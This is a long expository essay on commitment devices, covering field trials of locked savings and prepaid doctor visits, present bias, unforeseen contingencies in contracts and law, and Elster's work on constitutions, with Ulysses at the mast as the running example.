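Half of the accounts never received a second deposit, and only six of the 62 clients who had set a target amount reached it within the year. The lock prevented withdrawals, but many clients had trouble making deposits. When 110 of the date-based accounts matured, the owners of 109 left their savings in place. They may have been satisfied with the accounts, although some of these accounts probably held little more than the opening 100 pesos.

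### Penalties that savers chose for themselves

In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) tested an instalment account, which committed people to making deposits. The experiment took place in the same region of the Philippines, with a different bank and 913 people from poorer neighbourhoods, nearly all of them women who managed a household budget. A bank representative helped them plan how to save for a coming expense such as school fees, typically over four or five months, and gave them a free ordinary account. The representative then offered the instalment account to a randomly chosen half of them.

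Clients who accepted agreed to deposit a fixed sum every week or every two weeks. If they fell three instalments behind, the bank closed the account and gave part of their savings to charity as a penalty. Clients chose the penalty when they signed, with a minimum of 150 pesos, or 250 for larger savings goals, which is roughly a day's wage.

Of the 423 people who heard the offer, 114 (27 per cent) accepted, and four-fifths of those chose the lowest penalty allowed. Fifty-one clients completed their plan and 63 (55 per cent) defaulted. Thirty-one of the defaulters lost everything they had put into the account.

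The offer still raised average savings at the bank by 429 pesos, even after subtracting the penalties. A locked account like the Green Bank's, which John offered to another quarter of the sample, raised them by 148 pesos. The average of 429 pesos combines people who saved for their children's school fees with people who paid a fine and saved nothing.

### Knowing only part of one's own bias

John's explanation is that many clients knew they had a self-control problem but underestimated it. Economists call people sophisticated if they know how strong their present bias will be, and naive if they expect to have none in future. Partially aware people expect some bias, but less than they will have.

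Suppose a woman has to put aside 100 this month for a purchase that will be worth 130 to her later. Her β is 0.5, so when she has to save, the purchase counts as only 65 and she would rather spend the money. A penalty of 35 would be just enough to make her save. But if she expects her β to be 0.7, she thinks the purchase will count as 91 and that a penalty of 9 will be enough. She agrees to a penalty of 9, then spends the money anyway and pays it.

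The table shows her outcomes under different beliefs about herself. Her true β is 0.5 throughout, and the last column compares each outcome with having no device.

| β she expects | Penalty she chooses | What she does | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35 | Saves | +30 |
| 0.6 | 22 | Spends and pays the penalty | −22 |
| 0.7 | 9 | Spends and pays the penalty | −9 |
| 0.8 | None | Spends | 0 |

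Her estimate of herself is furthest off in the 0.8 row, but she loses nothing there because she thinks she can save without help. She loses most at 0.6, where her estimate is nearly right. In John's model, any overestimate of β leads to default because people choose the smallest penalty they believe will work. Someone who knew that her estimate might be off could add a safety margin or refuse the contract.

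A very large penalty would hold almost anyone to a commitment, but it is risky. Suppose there is a 30% chance that illness or lost work will make saving impossible, and that the woman would still owe the penalty. The expected benefit of a device that works is then 21. A penalty of 35 costs her 10.5 on average, so the device is still worth having. A woman with a β of 0.2 would need a penalty of 74, which costs 22.2 on average, so if she knew her β she would do better not to sign up. If she wrongly believed her β was 0.7, she would expect a penalty of 9 to be enough, at an average cost of only 2.7. The people most eager to sign up can therefore be those who overestimate their self-control.

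A bank can't easily fix this by raising the minimum penalty. A minimum of 40 would make the woman in the table save, but with a minimum of 20 she would still spend the money, and if she had expected a β of 0.7, her loss would rise from 9 to 20.

### Was it bad luck?

The timing of the defaults doesn't fit the explanation that clients chose sensibly and then ran into trouble. If they had, the defaults should have come at a fairly steady rate, but 35 of the 63 defaulters never made a deposit after the first. For emergencies to explain this, about 31 per cent of clients would have had to suffer one almost immediately, whereas people's own reports imply a rate of about 3 per cent a week. A tropical storm hit the region in December, but 41 accounts had already defaulted by then.

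John also tried to measure how well people knew themselves. The survey asked them to imagine winning ten restaurant dinners to use over two years, and to say how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. Other questions, about sums of money at different dates, identified people whose choices showed present bias. Within this group, people who reported little temptation were more likely to open an instalment account and then default. Those who reported strong temptation tended not to open one, and when they did, they chose higher penalties.

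This fits the theory, but it's much weaker evidence than the timing of the defaults. Only about one person in six showed present bias on the money questions. Among the account holders alone, the link between self-knowledge and default could be due to chance. Women with little say over household money also defaulted more often, so some may have found that setting money aside every week caused arguments at home.

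When the bank invited clients to order the account again, 71 per cent of defaulters declined, as did 35 per cent of those who had succeeded. Some of the successful clients may have had nothing more to save for. John calculated that the 51 successful clients could have covered all the penalties by paying 223 pesos each, about 8 per cent of their average savings goal. Offering the account may therefore have done more good than harm overall, while leaving most of the people who took it worse off.

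### Paying in advance for a doctor

Bai, Handel and colleagues found the same pattern in rural Punjab, India, but with less benefit to offset it (*Self-control and demand for preventive health*, 2020). They studied 1,725 adults with high blood pressure or at high risk of it. Doctors recommend a check-up every two months, but the condition has few everyday symptoms and is easy to ignore.

In one version of the contract, patients paid 135 rupees in advance for three visits. Of this, 90 rupees covered the fees and 45 were a deposit, and patients got 15 rupees of the deposit back at each visit. They therefore received 15 rupees on the day of a visit instead of paying the usual 30. In another version, patients chose their own deposit, and more than 80 per cent of those who signed chose zero.

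About 14 per cent of patients accepted either version of the contract at full price. Between 62 and 77 per cent of buyers, depending on the contract, never came for a visit. Around 10 per cent of the people offered a full-price contract saw the doctor at least once, compared with 9 per cent of those offered nothing, a difference that could be due to chance. Blood pressure didn't improve either. Reminders shortly before the contracts expired had no effect, so forgetfulness probably doesn't explain the missed visits.

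Patients in the group offered the fixed deposit paid for 136 visits and made 47. Bai and colleagues calculated that each visit would have to be worth 115 rupees for the group to break even. Using a model of the patients' decisions, they estimated an average β of 0.365, while patients on average expected theirs to be 0.795. The model also implied that a slightly larger deposit would have increased the losses, much as a minimum penalty of 20 does in the savings example.

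John's survey of earlier trials shows that people commonly break commitments they chose. The table gives some of its figures alongside John's own.

| Device | Share who accepted | Share of those who kept to it | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings locked until a target amount, Philippines | 28% (including accounts locked until a date) | 10% | Savings stay locked |
| Instalment savings, Philippines | 27% | 45% | 150–300 pesos |
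| Savings forfeited after a failed nicotine test | 11% | 34% | The savings |
| Pledge never to go 14 days without visiting the gym | 12% | 63% | The stake, $58 on average |
| Data-entry pay cut for missing a chosen target | 36% | 97% | Half the day's earnings |

The data-entry workers did so much better partly because the experimenters set a large penalty and the workers chose cautious targets. A commitment device can help even when most people who use it miss their target. Most smokers who signed the contract failed the nicotine test, but offering the contract raised the share of people who quit by 3 percentage points.

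### When the plan no longer fits

A higher penalty would have held more of John's savers to their plans, including those who had good reason to stop. The instalment account let clients fall two payments behind without defaulting, and close the account free of charge after a medical emergency, a death in the family, a natural disaster or a move out of the area. Nobody used this escape clause during the six months of the study, although 45 per cent of the people surveyed reported some kind of emergency. Clients were more likely to default if an earner in the household had fallen seriously ill or died.

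The clause didn't cover some emergencies, such as a lost job or a bad month for business. Still, some clients probably paid a penalty they could have avoided, perhaps because they had forgotten the clause or thought the paperwork not worth the money. The Green Bank had a similar clause, which required a hospital bill, a death certificate or official proof of a move, and nobody used that in its first six months either.

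People who foresee such trouble may sensibly refuse to be bound. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, asked why commitment devices are rare outside experiments if so many people have a present bias. The model concerns a single task that takes about an hour, such as joining a pension plan. The effort is equivalent to losing $20 on average, but it varies from day to day between nothing and $40, and the person learns each day's figure only that morning. Every day of delay costs another $5. No contract can depend on how busy the person is, so the best available device is a deadline that forces her to do the task on the first day.

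Someone with no bias would wait until the task costs $20 or less, and her total cost, including the delay, would average $15. Someone with a β of 0.7 would wait until it costs less than about $14.70, and her total would average $16. With the deadline, the average is $20, because the task may be expensive on the first day. The person with the bias refuses the deadline, even if it is free and she knows her bias exactly, because it would add $4 to her average cost, while procrastination adds only about $1.

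If each day of delay cost $15 instead, she would expect to lose about $21.30 without a deadline, so a free one would save her $1.30. The saving would disappear if the contract took $5 worth of time and money to set up. If she thought her β would be 0.85 when it was really 0.7, she would expect even a free deadline to save her only 4 cents.

Laibson's model shows that refusing a commitment device is poor evidence of either weak resolve or ignorance of one's bias. Laibson didn't conclude that nobody should want commitment. The results may differ for other tasks, and many people may want a device that costs almost nothing.

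In a recent experiment, Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, put a price on both precommitment and flexibility in decisions about disclosing personal information, and also found that people favoured flexibility. Many researchers had blamed present bias for people giving away data they say they want to protect. Cofone argues that people are mostly unsure what companies will do with their data and what harm might follow, so they want to be able to change their minds.

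### Buying a device without needing it

Choosing a commitment device is also poor evidence that someone needs it. Carrera and colleagues, in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), offered gym members some contracts that paid them only if they exercised often and others that paid only if they exercised rarely. Members could instead have taken at least as much money with no conditions. About half of those who accepted a contract to exercise more also accepted one to exercise less. It is hard to see how one self-control problem could explain both choices. Some people may have misunderstood the offer, or agreed to something that sounded worthwhile without thinking hard about it.

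The contracts to exercise more did increase attendance. But when Carrera and colleagues gave people information that made them more aware of their bias, fewer wanted a contract. This agrees with John's finding that better self-knowledge can reduce demand for commitment.

In the Indian trial, take-up of the contract with a self-chosen deposit rose from 14 to 39 per cent when the visits were half price. Yet patients offered a half-price contract were no more likely to see the doctor than patients who got the same discount with no contract. Some of the extra buyers may have wanted the discount rather than the commitment.

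Some people who choose commitments seem to understand what they are choosing, so confusion does not explain all of the demand. Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, studied 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in India, most of whom gave up substantial payments to set themselves incentives to stay sober. By John's count, drivers who chose these incentives met the condition for payment in 63 per cent of later breath tests. In *Self Control and Commitment*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues had people divide money between an ordinary account and one with limits on withdrawals. When both paid the same interest, people put the most money into the strictest version of the limited account. J-PAL (2021), a research network that runs randomised trials on poverty, reviewed twelve evaluations of 21 commitment savings products and found no single design that suited everyone.

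### From individuals to organisations

These trials studied savers, patients, smokers and drivers, so the default rates are weak evidence of how often a company or a government would break a commitment. An organisation has no single present-bias parameter (β). It may abandon a rule because of temptation, but also because it has new managers, power has shifted among the old ones, or it has better information. It can also hire people to work out the rule's drawbacks in advance.

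In other ways, organisations may find it harder to bind themselves than John's savers did. The bank held the savers' opening deposit and collected the penalty without asking them again, whereas an organisation often writes, interprets and enforces its own rule. The savers also found out within weeks whether their penalty was large enough, and most of those who failed declined to try again. An organisation's rule for rare events may go untested for years.

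The reasoning about weak penalties does apply more widely. People who set their own penalty and underestimate the future temptation are likely to set it too low. Neither sincerity at the time of signing nor accepting a penalty therefore proves that a signer will keep the rule. Judging that requires separate evidence about what breaking the rule would be worth to them when the time comes.

Organisations can also supply commitments that individuals fail to arrange for themselves. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) describes private institutions that restrict their members' choices for the members' own good. Some people join because they know they are biased and want the restriction. Others are unaware of their bias and join because existing members seem to be doing well, so they become bound by rules that other people designed to correct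 it.

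## Situations the rule-maker did not foresee

The escape clause in John's savings contract didn't cover job loss, but the bank could have added a line for it, since everyone knows that people lose jobs. Other gaps are harder to close, either because only the person bound by the rule can observe the event, because nobody can define it even though everyone would recognise it, or because the rule-maker never thought of it. Only the last kind is an unforeseen contingency in the strict sense.

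### The missing row

Ulysses could face all of these situations at the mast. He may expect that tight ropes could injure his hands. But only he would feel the injury, and he would make the same complaint if he just wanted to reach the Sirens. His crew could not tell whether he was really hurt, just as nobody else can check the needs of the saver in Amador and colleagues' model.

He may also expect the sea to turn dangerous in some way that any sailor would recognise but no order could describe. Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli model this difficulty in *Unforeseen Contingencies*. The people in their model can work out their expected payoffs, and so foresee how much they stand to lose on average, but they can't write an agreement that describes the relevant events even approximately.

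Finally, a brazier may tip over in the bow and set the ship on fire, which Ulysses has never thought about.

Suppose Ulysses is choosing between being tied to the mast and putting wax in his own ears, which would leave him free to act but unable to hear the Sirens' song. He values hearing the song at 10 and his life at 1,000. The table shows how much he could lose by being tied up if something goes wrong.

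| Event | Probability | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured hands | 5% | 20 | 1 |
| Dangerous sea | 0.2% | 1,000 | 2 |
| Fire in the bow | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |

Ulysses fills in the first two rows, finds an expected loss of 3 and chooses the ropes. With the fire included, the expected loss is 13, and he should choose the wax. He can estimate the probability of an injury that nobody else can see and of a danger that he can't define, so he can include both in his calculation. He has no row for the fire because he didn't foresee it, and estimating the other rows more carefully won't reveal it.

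Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) point out in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* that failing to think of an event is different from giving it a probability of zero. If a crewman remarked that the ship might or might not catch fire, Ulysses could change his plan if he had never thought of a fire, but he would learn nothing if he had already considered one and ruled it out. Dekel and colleagues suspect that people could usually think of such events if they took enough time, but don't get around to it.

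The standard model of knowledge cannot represent this kind of ignorance. A basketball fan who doesn't know how Vancouver did against Sacramento knows that he doesn't know. If he has never imagined an NBA team in Toulouse, he doesn't know whether there will be one and is unaware that he doesn't know. Dekel and colleagues proved that, under three plausible assumptions about unawareness, a person in the standard model is never unaware of anything. The model uses a single list of possibilities to describe both how the world might be and how the person thinks it might be, but someone who has overlooked a possibility must have a shorter list.

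Overlooking possible events is often harmless. Hardly any drivers think about ambulances or building sites when they choose a route to work, but they can still choose well if they know how long each route usually takes, because those times already include such delays. If many captains had sailed past the Sirens tied to the mast, Ulysses could likewise count how many had died of causes that a free man would have avoided, and include that risk in his decision without listing each cause. But nobody has made the trip that way before, so he has no past cases to count.

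### Ignorance of fact and unsettled aims

Legal philosophers usually illustrate the problem with a rule against taking vehicles into a park. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote that people who make rules in advance have two connected handicaps. They don't know all the combinations of circumstances the future may bring, and partly for that reason, they have not settled what they want.

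A council that bans vehicles from a park has cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and has decided that peace and quiet justifies keeping them out. Then a child brings an electric toy car to the park. After learning that such toys exist, the council still has to decide how much quiet it would give up for the children's pleasure, a question it had no reason to consider before.

A small fire would put Ulysses in the same position. Would he want the crew to untie him within earshot of the Sirens if the fire threatened only the cargo, or if it threatened two of the rowers? He has never weighed these losses against the danger from the song, so the crew can't work out the answer from his order. AI companies that write release rules for models nobody has built yet also have both problems.

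One response is to fix the meaning of the words and apply them whatever happens. Hart objected that this settles questions "in advance, but also in the dark". He had debated the point with the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller in 1958. Schauer (2008) calls their exchange a landmark of modern jurisprudence in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by doubtful ones. Fuller replied that the words of a rule can never settle a case by themselves. He imagined local patriots wanting to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park. It is far from clear that the rule against vehicles should keep out a war memorial, even though a truck is a vehicle.

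The fire on Ulysses' ship is more like Fuller's truck than Hart's toy car. Ulysses ordered the crew to tie him tighter if he asked for release. That order clearly applies even if he asks because the ship is burning, so more precise wording would not have helped.

Hart also argued that law must be uncertain in borderline cases because language is. Flores (2012), in *H.L.A. Hart's "The Concept of Law" and the Moderate Indeterminacy Thesis Reconsidered*, replies that this doesn't follow, since a court can look beyond the words of a law to decide what it requires. That seems right, but the two handicaps remain. A court that looks to the purpose of the park rule will find that nobody had decided between quiet and toy cars.

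Hart thought that how legal systems deal with unforeseen situations depends on how much the cases vary. A legislature may require industries to have safe systems of work and leave an agency to define "safe" for each industry, perhaps after an inquiry. It may also require everyone to take reasonable care and let courts decide afterwards who failed to. A fixed rule suits conduct such as killing, because very few circumstances would change our minds about it, and those, such as self-defence, are easy to identify.

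Rule-makers can ask how many circumstances would make them want an exception, which is a more practical test than asking whether they have foreseen everything. Ulysses ordered his crew to keep him tied up, and he would want a good many exceptions to that order. He would want very few if he had instead ordered them to keep him away from the Sirens' meadow.

### Leaving options open for surprises

How should people value a choice whose result depends on something they haven't thought of? Dekel and colleagues describe someone who can buy an umbrella, save her money or invest it in Haiti, and who thinks only about whether it will rain. The umbrella is worth 5 if it rains and 6 if it doesn't, and saving is worth 0 if it rains and 8 if it doesn't. The investment is worth 10, or −100 if there is a revolution in Haiti. If the chance of rain is 50 per cent, the umbrella averages 5.5 and saving averages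 4, so the investment looks best to her. But the umbrella would be better if the chance of a revolution were just over 4 per cent.

Economists have proposed several ways to model an investor who has not foreseen a revolution. Modica, Rustichini and Tallon suggested that she assumes there will be no revolution and values the investment at 10. This describes someone who has overlooked the revolution, but it gives her no reason to be careful. In Ghirardato's model, she sees that the investment could bring either 10 or −100 and weights the two according to how pessimistic she is. This makes her careful, but only because she already knows that she could lose 100.

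Kreps (1992), in *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies*, looked instead for behaviour showing that people expect surprises without knowing what they will be. His earlier work had explained why people who are unsure of their future tastes prefer to have more options. In this paper he considered someone who can make a different plan for every situation she foresees. If she still wants several options within a single situation, she must expect something to happen that her description of the situation leaves out. For example, Ulysses could order the crew to sail if there is wind and row if there isn't. If he would rather let them choose between rowing and dropping anchor when there is no wind, he expects that calms may differ in ways he can't yet describe.

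Dekel and colleagues write the value of such a plan f as

V(f) = Σ over s, Σ over t, of max over b in f(s) of U(b, t, s)

Here s is a situation she foresees, f(s) is the set of options the plan leaves open in that situation, and U is the value of option b, with its likelihood included. She has not listed the extra circumstances t. An observer infers them from how much she would give up to keep her options open.

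This is a sensible account of people who know their own limits, but it doesn't help those who believe their list is complete, since they would see no point in keeping options open. Each t represents how good each option might turn out to be, rather than an event like a fire. In Kreps's version, several different sets of t's can explain the same choices, so the number of t's doesn't measure how worried someone is about surprises. Dekel and colleagues removed this ambiguity by letting the menus include lotteries, which leaves only one set that fits.

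Later choices can reveal what someone overlooked. Ahn and Sarver work out when the options people keep are consistent with the choices they later make. If someone saw no value in keeping an option but then chooses it, she failed to foresee a situation in which she would want it. She learns this too late to change her first rule, but she could use it when writing the next one.

After a surprise, people have to fit a new possibility into their beliefs. Bayesian updating, the usual method of revising beliefs, changes the probabilities of known possibilities but has no step for adding a new one. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this, which they called reverse Bayesianism. When a new possibility is added, the probabilities of the old ones all fall by the same proportion, so their relative odds stay the same. Ulysses put the chance of injured hands at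 5 per cent and of a dangerous sea at 0.2 per cent. If he now gives a fire a 1 per cent chance, those fall to 4.95 and 0.198 per cent, and injured hands are still 25 times as likely as a dangerous sea.

The rule does not specify how much probability Ulysses should give the fire. It is also less convincing when the discovery is evidence about the possibilities he had already considered. If the brazier fell over because a careless crewman stowed it badly, Ulysses might reasonably worry more about the knots too. He can also revise his beliefs only after he notices the new possibility, when the crew have already tied him up.

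### Can a contract cover events that nobody can describe?

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that people don't need to describe future events in a contract as long as they can foresee what those events will be worth to them. In their simple case, a buyer will need a product next year but can't yet say which one. Suppose they know that the right product will be worth 100 to the buyer and cost the seller 60 to make, and that any other will be worthless. The two agree that next year the seller will name a product, and the buyer will either take it for 100 or refuse it and pay nothing. This gives the seller a reason to name the right product. Since the buyer gains nothing from a purchase at that price, the seller can pay him 20 in advance to share the profit.

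The general argument has five premises.

1. The parties know how much they might gain or lose and how likely each result is, even if they don't know what will bring it about. Maskin and Tirole note that economists who blame incomplete contracts on unforeseen events usually assume this much foresight themselves.
2. The parties care only about these gains and losses. They can therefore write the contract in terms of payoffs, use numbers as placeholders for the actions, and fill in the actions later.
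3. When the time comes, both parties know what has happened, and a court can check whether a proposed action is possible.
4. A system of challenges and fines can make them fill in the actions honestly. Suppose one party claims that an action is worth 50 to him when it is really worth 70. The other can challenge him to choose between the action and 60 in cash. He will prefer the action, which exposes the lie, and he pays a large fine.
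5. The contract does not need to treat two situations differently if they offer the parties the same choices in terms of payoffs.

If all five hold, the parties can do as well as if they had been able to describe everything in advance. They wouldn't normally have to go through the whole procedure. One could propose a single action and the other accept it, because both know what would happen if they disagreed.

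The fifth premise fails more often than it may seem to. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker whose product comes out blue if he worked hard and red if he shirked, while its quality depends partly on luck. A contract that mentioned the colour could pay him for effort alone and spare him the risk of bad luck. But if the parties don't foresee the colours, they can't get this information later by asking about payoffs, because neither of them cares which colour the product is. So people may have to name in advance the evidence they will use to judge conduct, even if they can leave the actions blank. In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, Maskin acknowledges that being unable to describe events can matter when the theorem's conditions fail.

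The first premise is the hardest to accept for real surprises. Someone who hasn't thought of a fire may also underestimate how much he could lose. Dekel and colleagues considered the premise inappropriate for unforeseen contingencies but doubted that dropping it would change the theory in interesting ways.

Most of the debate has been about renegotiation. The system of fines keeps people honest by threatening both parties with bad results, such as a fine paid to an outsider. But if a fine came due, the two would rather cancel the contract and share the money, and if they expect to do that, the fine no longer deters them. The simple sale has a similar weakness. The buyer can refuse the right product at 100 and then offer 80 for it, and the seller will accept because 80 still covers the cost.

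Maskin and Tirole replied that rational people should be able to prevent this by registering the contract publicly and carrying it out before an arbitrator. They could also agree that anyone who produces evidence of a second contract collects a large penalty from the other party, so that neither would dare to sign one. The economist Oliver Hart pointed out that the parties might evade a ban on second contracts by trading through a middleman. Maskin and Tirole suggested banning such trades too, but only after someone has departed from the original agreement.

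They also showed that the result can hold even when the parties can renegotiate, if they dislike risk. The fine for a false challenge can be a gamble between them. For example, the challenger might have an even chance of paying the other party 12,000 or receiving 10,000 from him. The other party gains 1,000 on average, but the risk can make the gamble worth nothing to him, so he has no reason to provoke a false challenge. The challenger loses 1,000 on average and also bears the risk. Since no money goes to an outsider, the parties have no outside payment to avoid by colluding.

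This is a strong reply to economists who assumed nearly perfect foresight and then blamed gaps in contracts on a lack of it. Maskin and Tirole did not claim that real contracts have no gaps, and they agreed that renegotiation is common and important. Their argument is much less useful to Ulysses. Fines work on people who weigh them against what they might gain, but neither a fine nor an override cost would restrain a man who would die to hear more of the song.

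### When a constitution becomes dangerous

Elster, in *Ulises revisitado*, counts excessive rigidity among the obstacles to precommitment, along with the lack of a suitable device and devices whose drawbacks outweigh their benefits. He returned to these obstacles in *Ulysses Unbound*. One of his examples is a drug treatment in Norway that patients entered voluntarily but could not leave for three weeks. Someone who thinks an urgent problem might come up at work may sensibly refuse the treatment, because the staff have heard so many excuses that they would not believe a genuine one.

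Constitution-makers have had the same worry. At the Philadelphia convention of 1787, George Mason said that he had a mortal hatred of paper money but was unwilling to bar the legislature from issuing it, because he could not foresee every emergency. He added that the Americans could not have fought the War of Independence under such a ban. When Italy's parliament decided in 1946 not to put monetary stability into the constitution, one objection was that the government needed a free hand in wartime. Elster cites the lawyers' saying that a constitution is not a suicide pact, which goes back to a 1949 dissent by the American judge Robert Jackson.

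Mason and the Italians were thinking of wars, and both countries had just been through one. That may be typical, since Elster (1995) found in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* that people almost always write new constitutions after a crisis. Many constitutions provide emergency powers for war, but Elster is concerned with sudden economic shocks that don't count as emergencies in this sense, yet are large enough for a strict monetary rule to have a disastrous effect on employment.

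Many constitutions forbid amendments during a state of emergency. So do most of Israel's basic laws, which the country adopted one at a time after opponents of a rigid constitution prevailed. The ban makes sense if the danger is panic, or a leader who wants to use a crisis to change the rules permanently. But if the crisis has shown that a rule is a mistake, the ban keeps that rule in force when it does the most harm.

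### Four ways to untie Ulysses

Suppose a fire that Ulysses had not planned for starts in the bow while he is tied to the mast. He sees it and shouts, but the rowers face the stern and have wax in their ears, so they can't see the fire or hear him. When he signals with his eyebrows, they tie him tighter, because he ordered them to do that if he asked to be released.

The wax in the crew's ears blocks the Sirens' song and also stops Ulysses from talking them out of their orders. In Maskin and Tirole's terms, it rules out renegotiation. But it also blocks news of the fire. Ulysses needs an order that lets the crew act on such news without helping him reach the Sirens.

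Ulysses could list exceptions. The crew might have orders to untie him if the ship is burning or leaking, or if pirates attack. If he signals that there is a fire, they can look for themselves, so a false alarm won't free him. But if the list includes an injury to his hands, he will claim to have one as soon as he hears the song. A list also gives people a reason to bring about one of the exceptions. Ulysses can hardly start a fire while tied up, but a saver who may withdraw money for a medical emergency can look for a doctor willing to certify one.

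The main weakness of a list is that Ulysses has to think of fire before he can include it. A longer list covers more but is harder to remember and check. Elster similarly argues that a monetary policy rule that gave the best response to every contingency would be impossibly complex.

A general emergency clause avoids this problem. Ulysses could tell the crew to untie him in any emergency where he would have wanted them to, which covers the fire and everything else he failed to foresee. But somebody has to decide what counts as an emergency, as with the escape clauses for central banks. If Ulysses decides, he could get himself untied without lying, because he may sincerely believe that the knowledge the Sirens promise would help him bring his men home safely and that sailing past would be the real disaster.

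Politicians can also interpret a rule loosely when they want something badly enough. In 1962 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, wanted voters to elect the president directly. According to Elster, he bypassed the procedures for amending the constitution and called a referendum under an article that most legal experts thought did not apply to amendments.

Ulysses could instead leave the decision to someone he trusts. Eurylochus could keep the wax in his ears, so that the song doesn't tempt him, and sit facing the bow, where he would see the fire. He could then deal with dangers nobody had foreseen, without relying on Ulysses' word. Elster quotes an account of a single mother, Jeannette, who is going to a party where there will be crack cocaine. She leaves her children and the money for food and rent with a friend, and tells the friend not to give the money back before Monday, however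 much she begs. If one of the children needed a doctor on Saturday, the friend could pay for it, which would be impossible if the money were in a time-locked safe.

If Ulysses wants to reach the Sirens, he will try to influence Eurylochus. He can pretend to see danger by staring in horror at an empty patch of sea, or give Eurylochus a look that threatens punishment tomorrow, when Ulysses will be captain again. If Eurylochus takes out the wax to ask what is wrong, he will hear the song himself. Trusted people also have their own aims. Later in book 12, Eurylochus persuades the hungry crew to kill the sun god's cattle, although they have sworn to Ulysses not to touch them, and Eurylochus and the crew all drown as a result.

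Elster had a similar worry about central banks. An independent board that sets monetary policy may be disastrously rigid, or may care more about its reputation among other central bankers than about the public. He suggested letting a large majority of the legislature remove the board. Ulysses could likewise require Perimedes to agree before Eurylochus unties him. The crew would then be harder to fool, but the fire would have longer to spread while the two men reached agreement by gesture.

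The last remedy is to make the rule expire. Dekel and colleagues see an important advantage in short contracts, because people can anticipate the near future more easily than the distant future. An order that lapsed after an hour would limit the harm from anything Ulysses had overlooked and let him give a better order next time, but it would still keep him tied to the mast if the ship caught fire in the tenth minute.

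The timing can also go wrong. If Ulysses is to be freed after an hour, that would be long enough to sail well past the Sirens, but if the wind drops and the crew have to row, the hour might end while the ship is still within earshot. If he wanted to join the Sirens, he could then simply wait, without having to persuade or deceive anybody. Homer's Ulysses stays tied up until the ship is out of earshot, which is safer than a fixed time, although Homer does not explain how men with wax in their ears could tell.

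Regular reviews of a constitution raise the same question of timing. Thomas Jefferson favoured them and James Madison opposed them. Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 provided for an elected council to review it every seven years. Poland's constitution of 1791 called for a special assembly to review it every 25 years, but the constitution lasted only two years. Frequent reviews catch mistakes sooner, but they give a majority that dislikes a rule more chances to drop it when nothing has gone wrong.

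Ulysses would do best to combine these remedies. He could order the crew to untie him if they see a fire, let Eurylochus and Perimedes decide together whether any other danger justifies untying him, and end the order to keep him bound once the island is out of sight. He would then have to convince two men who can't hear him, whether he wanted to reach the Sirens or had noticed a real danger that they couldn't see.

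## Rules that bind other people

If Eurylochus and Perimedes mistook a real fire for one of Ulysses' tricks, they and the rowers would die with him, although only he wanted to hear the song. The early theory of self-binding barely covered the rest of the crew, because it dealt with people who restrain themselves and bear the consequences of their own mistakes. A constitution restrains kings, ministers, minorities and people not yet born, so it matters who wrote it and whether they meant to restrain themselves at all.

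### How Elster changed his mind

Many people have seen a constitution as a way for a society to bind itself. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, cites the American senator John Potter Stockton, who in 1871 compared constitutions to chains that men put on while sane to avoid killing themselves in a frenzy. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote of Peter sober binding Peter drunk. Elster's remarks about elections in *Ulysses and the Sirens* belonged to the same tradition.

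The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, Elster's friend and mentor, told him that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thought this "too stark", but closer to the truth than the view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. In *Ulises revisitado*, he admitted that he had taken the comparison with Ulysses more seriously than it deserved.

Elster's main reason was that a society, unlike even a divided person, has no part that makes long-term plans and can hold the other parts to them. Educated elites used to claim this role and took it upon themselves to restrain the majority's passions. He replied that no group has an inherent right to speak for everyone's long-term interest, and that those who claim to are usually opportunists and hypocrites.

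### Who restrained whom

Elster's plainest example comes from the French Revolution. In July 1789 Louis XVI gathered troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was meeting, and in September he summoned a regiment from Flanders. Each move set off an uprising that left him weaker. The assembly remembered this when it wrote the constitution of 1791, which forbade the king to bring troops within 30,000 toises (about 59 kilometres) of the legislature without its consent. Unlike Spinoza's kings, who had told their own judges to disobey them, Louis XVI was not consulted about the rule that bound him. Elster notes that the king's veto under the constitution did not extend to the constitution itself.

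A majority can use a constitution to bind its opponents. Suppose 51 per cent of a constituent assembly wants strong protection for property but fears that most people will soon disagree. Assemblies usually adopt constitutions by simple majority, so the 51 per cent can write the protection in and require a two-thirds vote to remove it. Its supporters then need only slightly more than a third of the votes to keep it. If the poor cannot vote yet, the 51 per cent may already represent only a minority of the population. Elster quotes the historian Thornton Anderson, who thought that the American founders had protected property in this way against the propertyless majorities they expected.

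Elster also gave up his own example from 1979, in which voters used periodic elections to protect themselves against their impulses. "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind," he wrote later, in a passage that Rothwell sets beside the original. If voters cannot recall politicians, the more likely explanation is that politicians did not want them to have that power.

The slip annoyed Elster because *Ulysses and the Sirens* had attacked people who explain institutions by their useful effects without further evidence. He now distinguished the question of whether a rule usefully restrains people, regardless of who made it or why, from the question of whether its makers adopted it to restrain themselves and their successors. Fixed terms may well protect voters from their own changes of mood, but that is no evidence that voters chose them for this purpose.

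People's stated reasons for proposing a rule don't prove their motives either. A Norwegian party once proposed a constitutional amendment to set aside part of the country's oil revenue for future pensions. The party said it wanted to protect future generations, but Elster thought it was mostly bidding for older people's votes.

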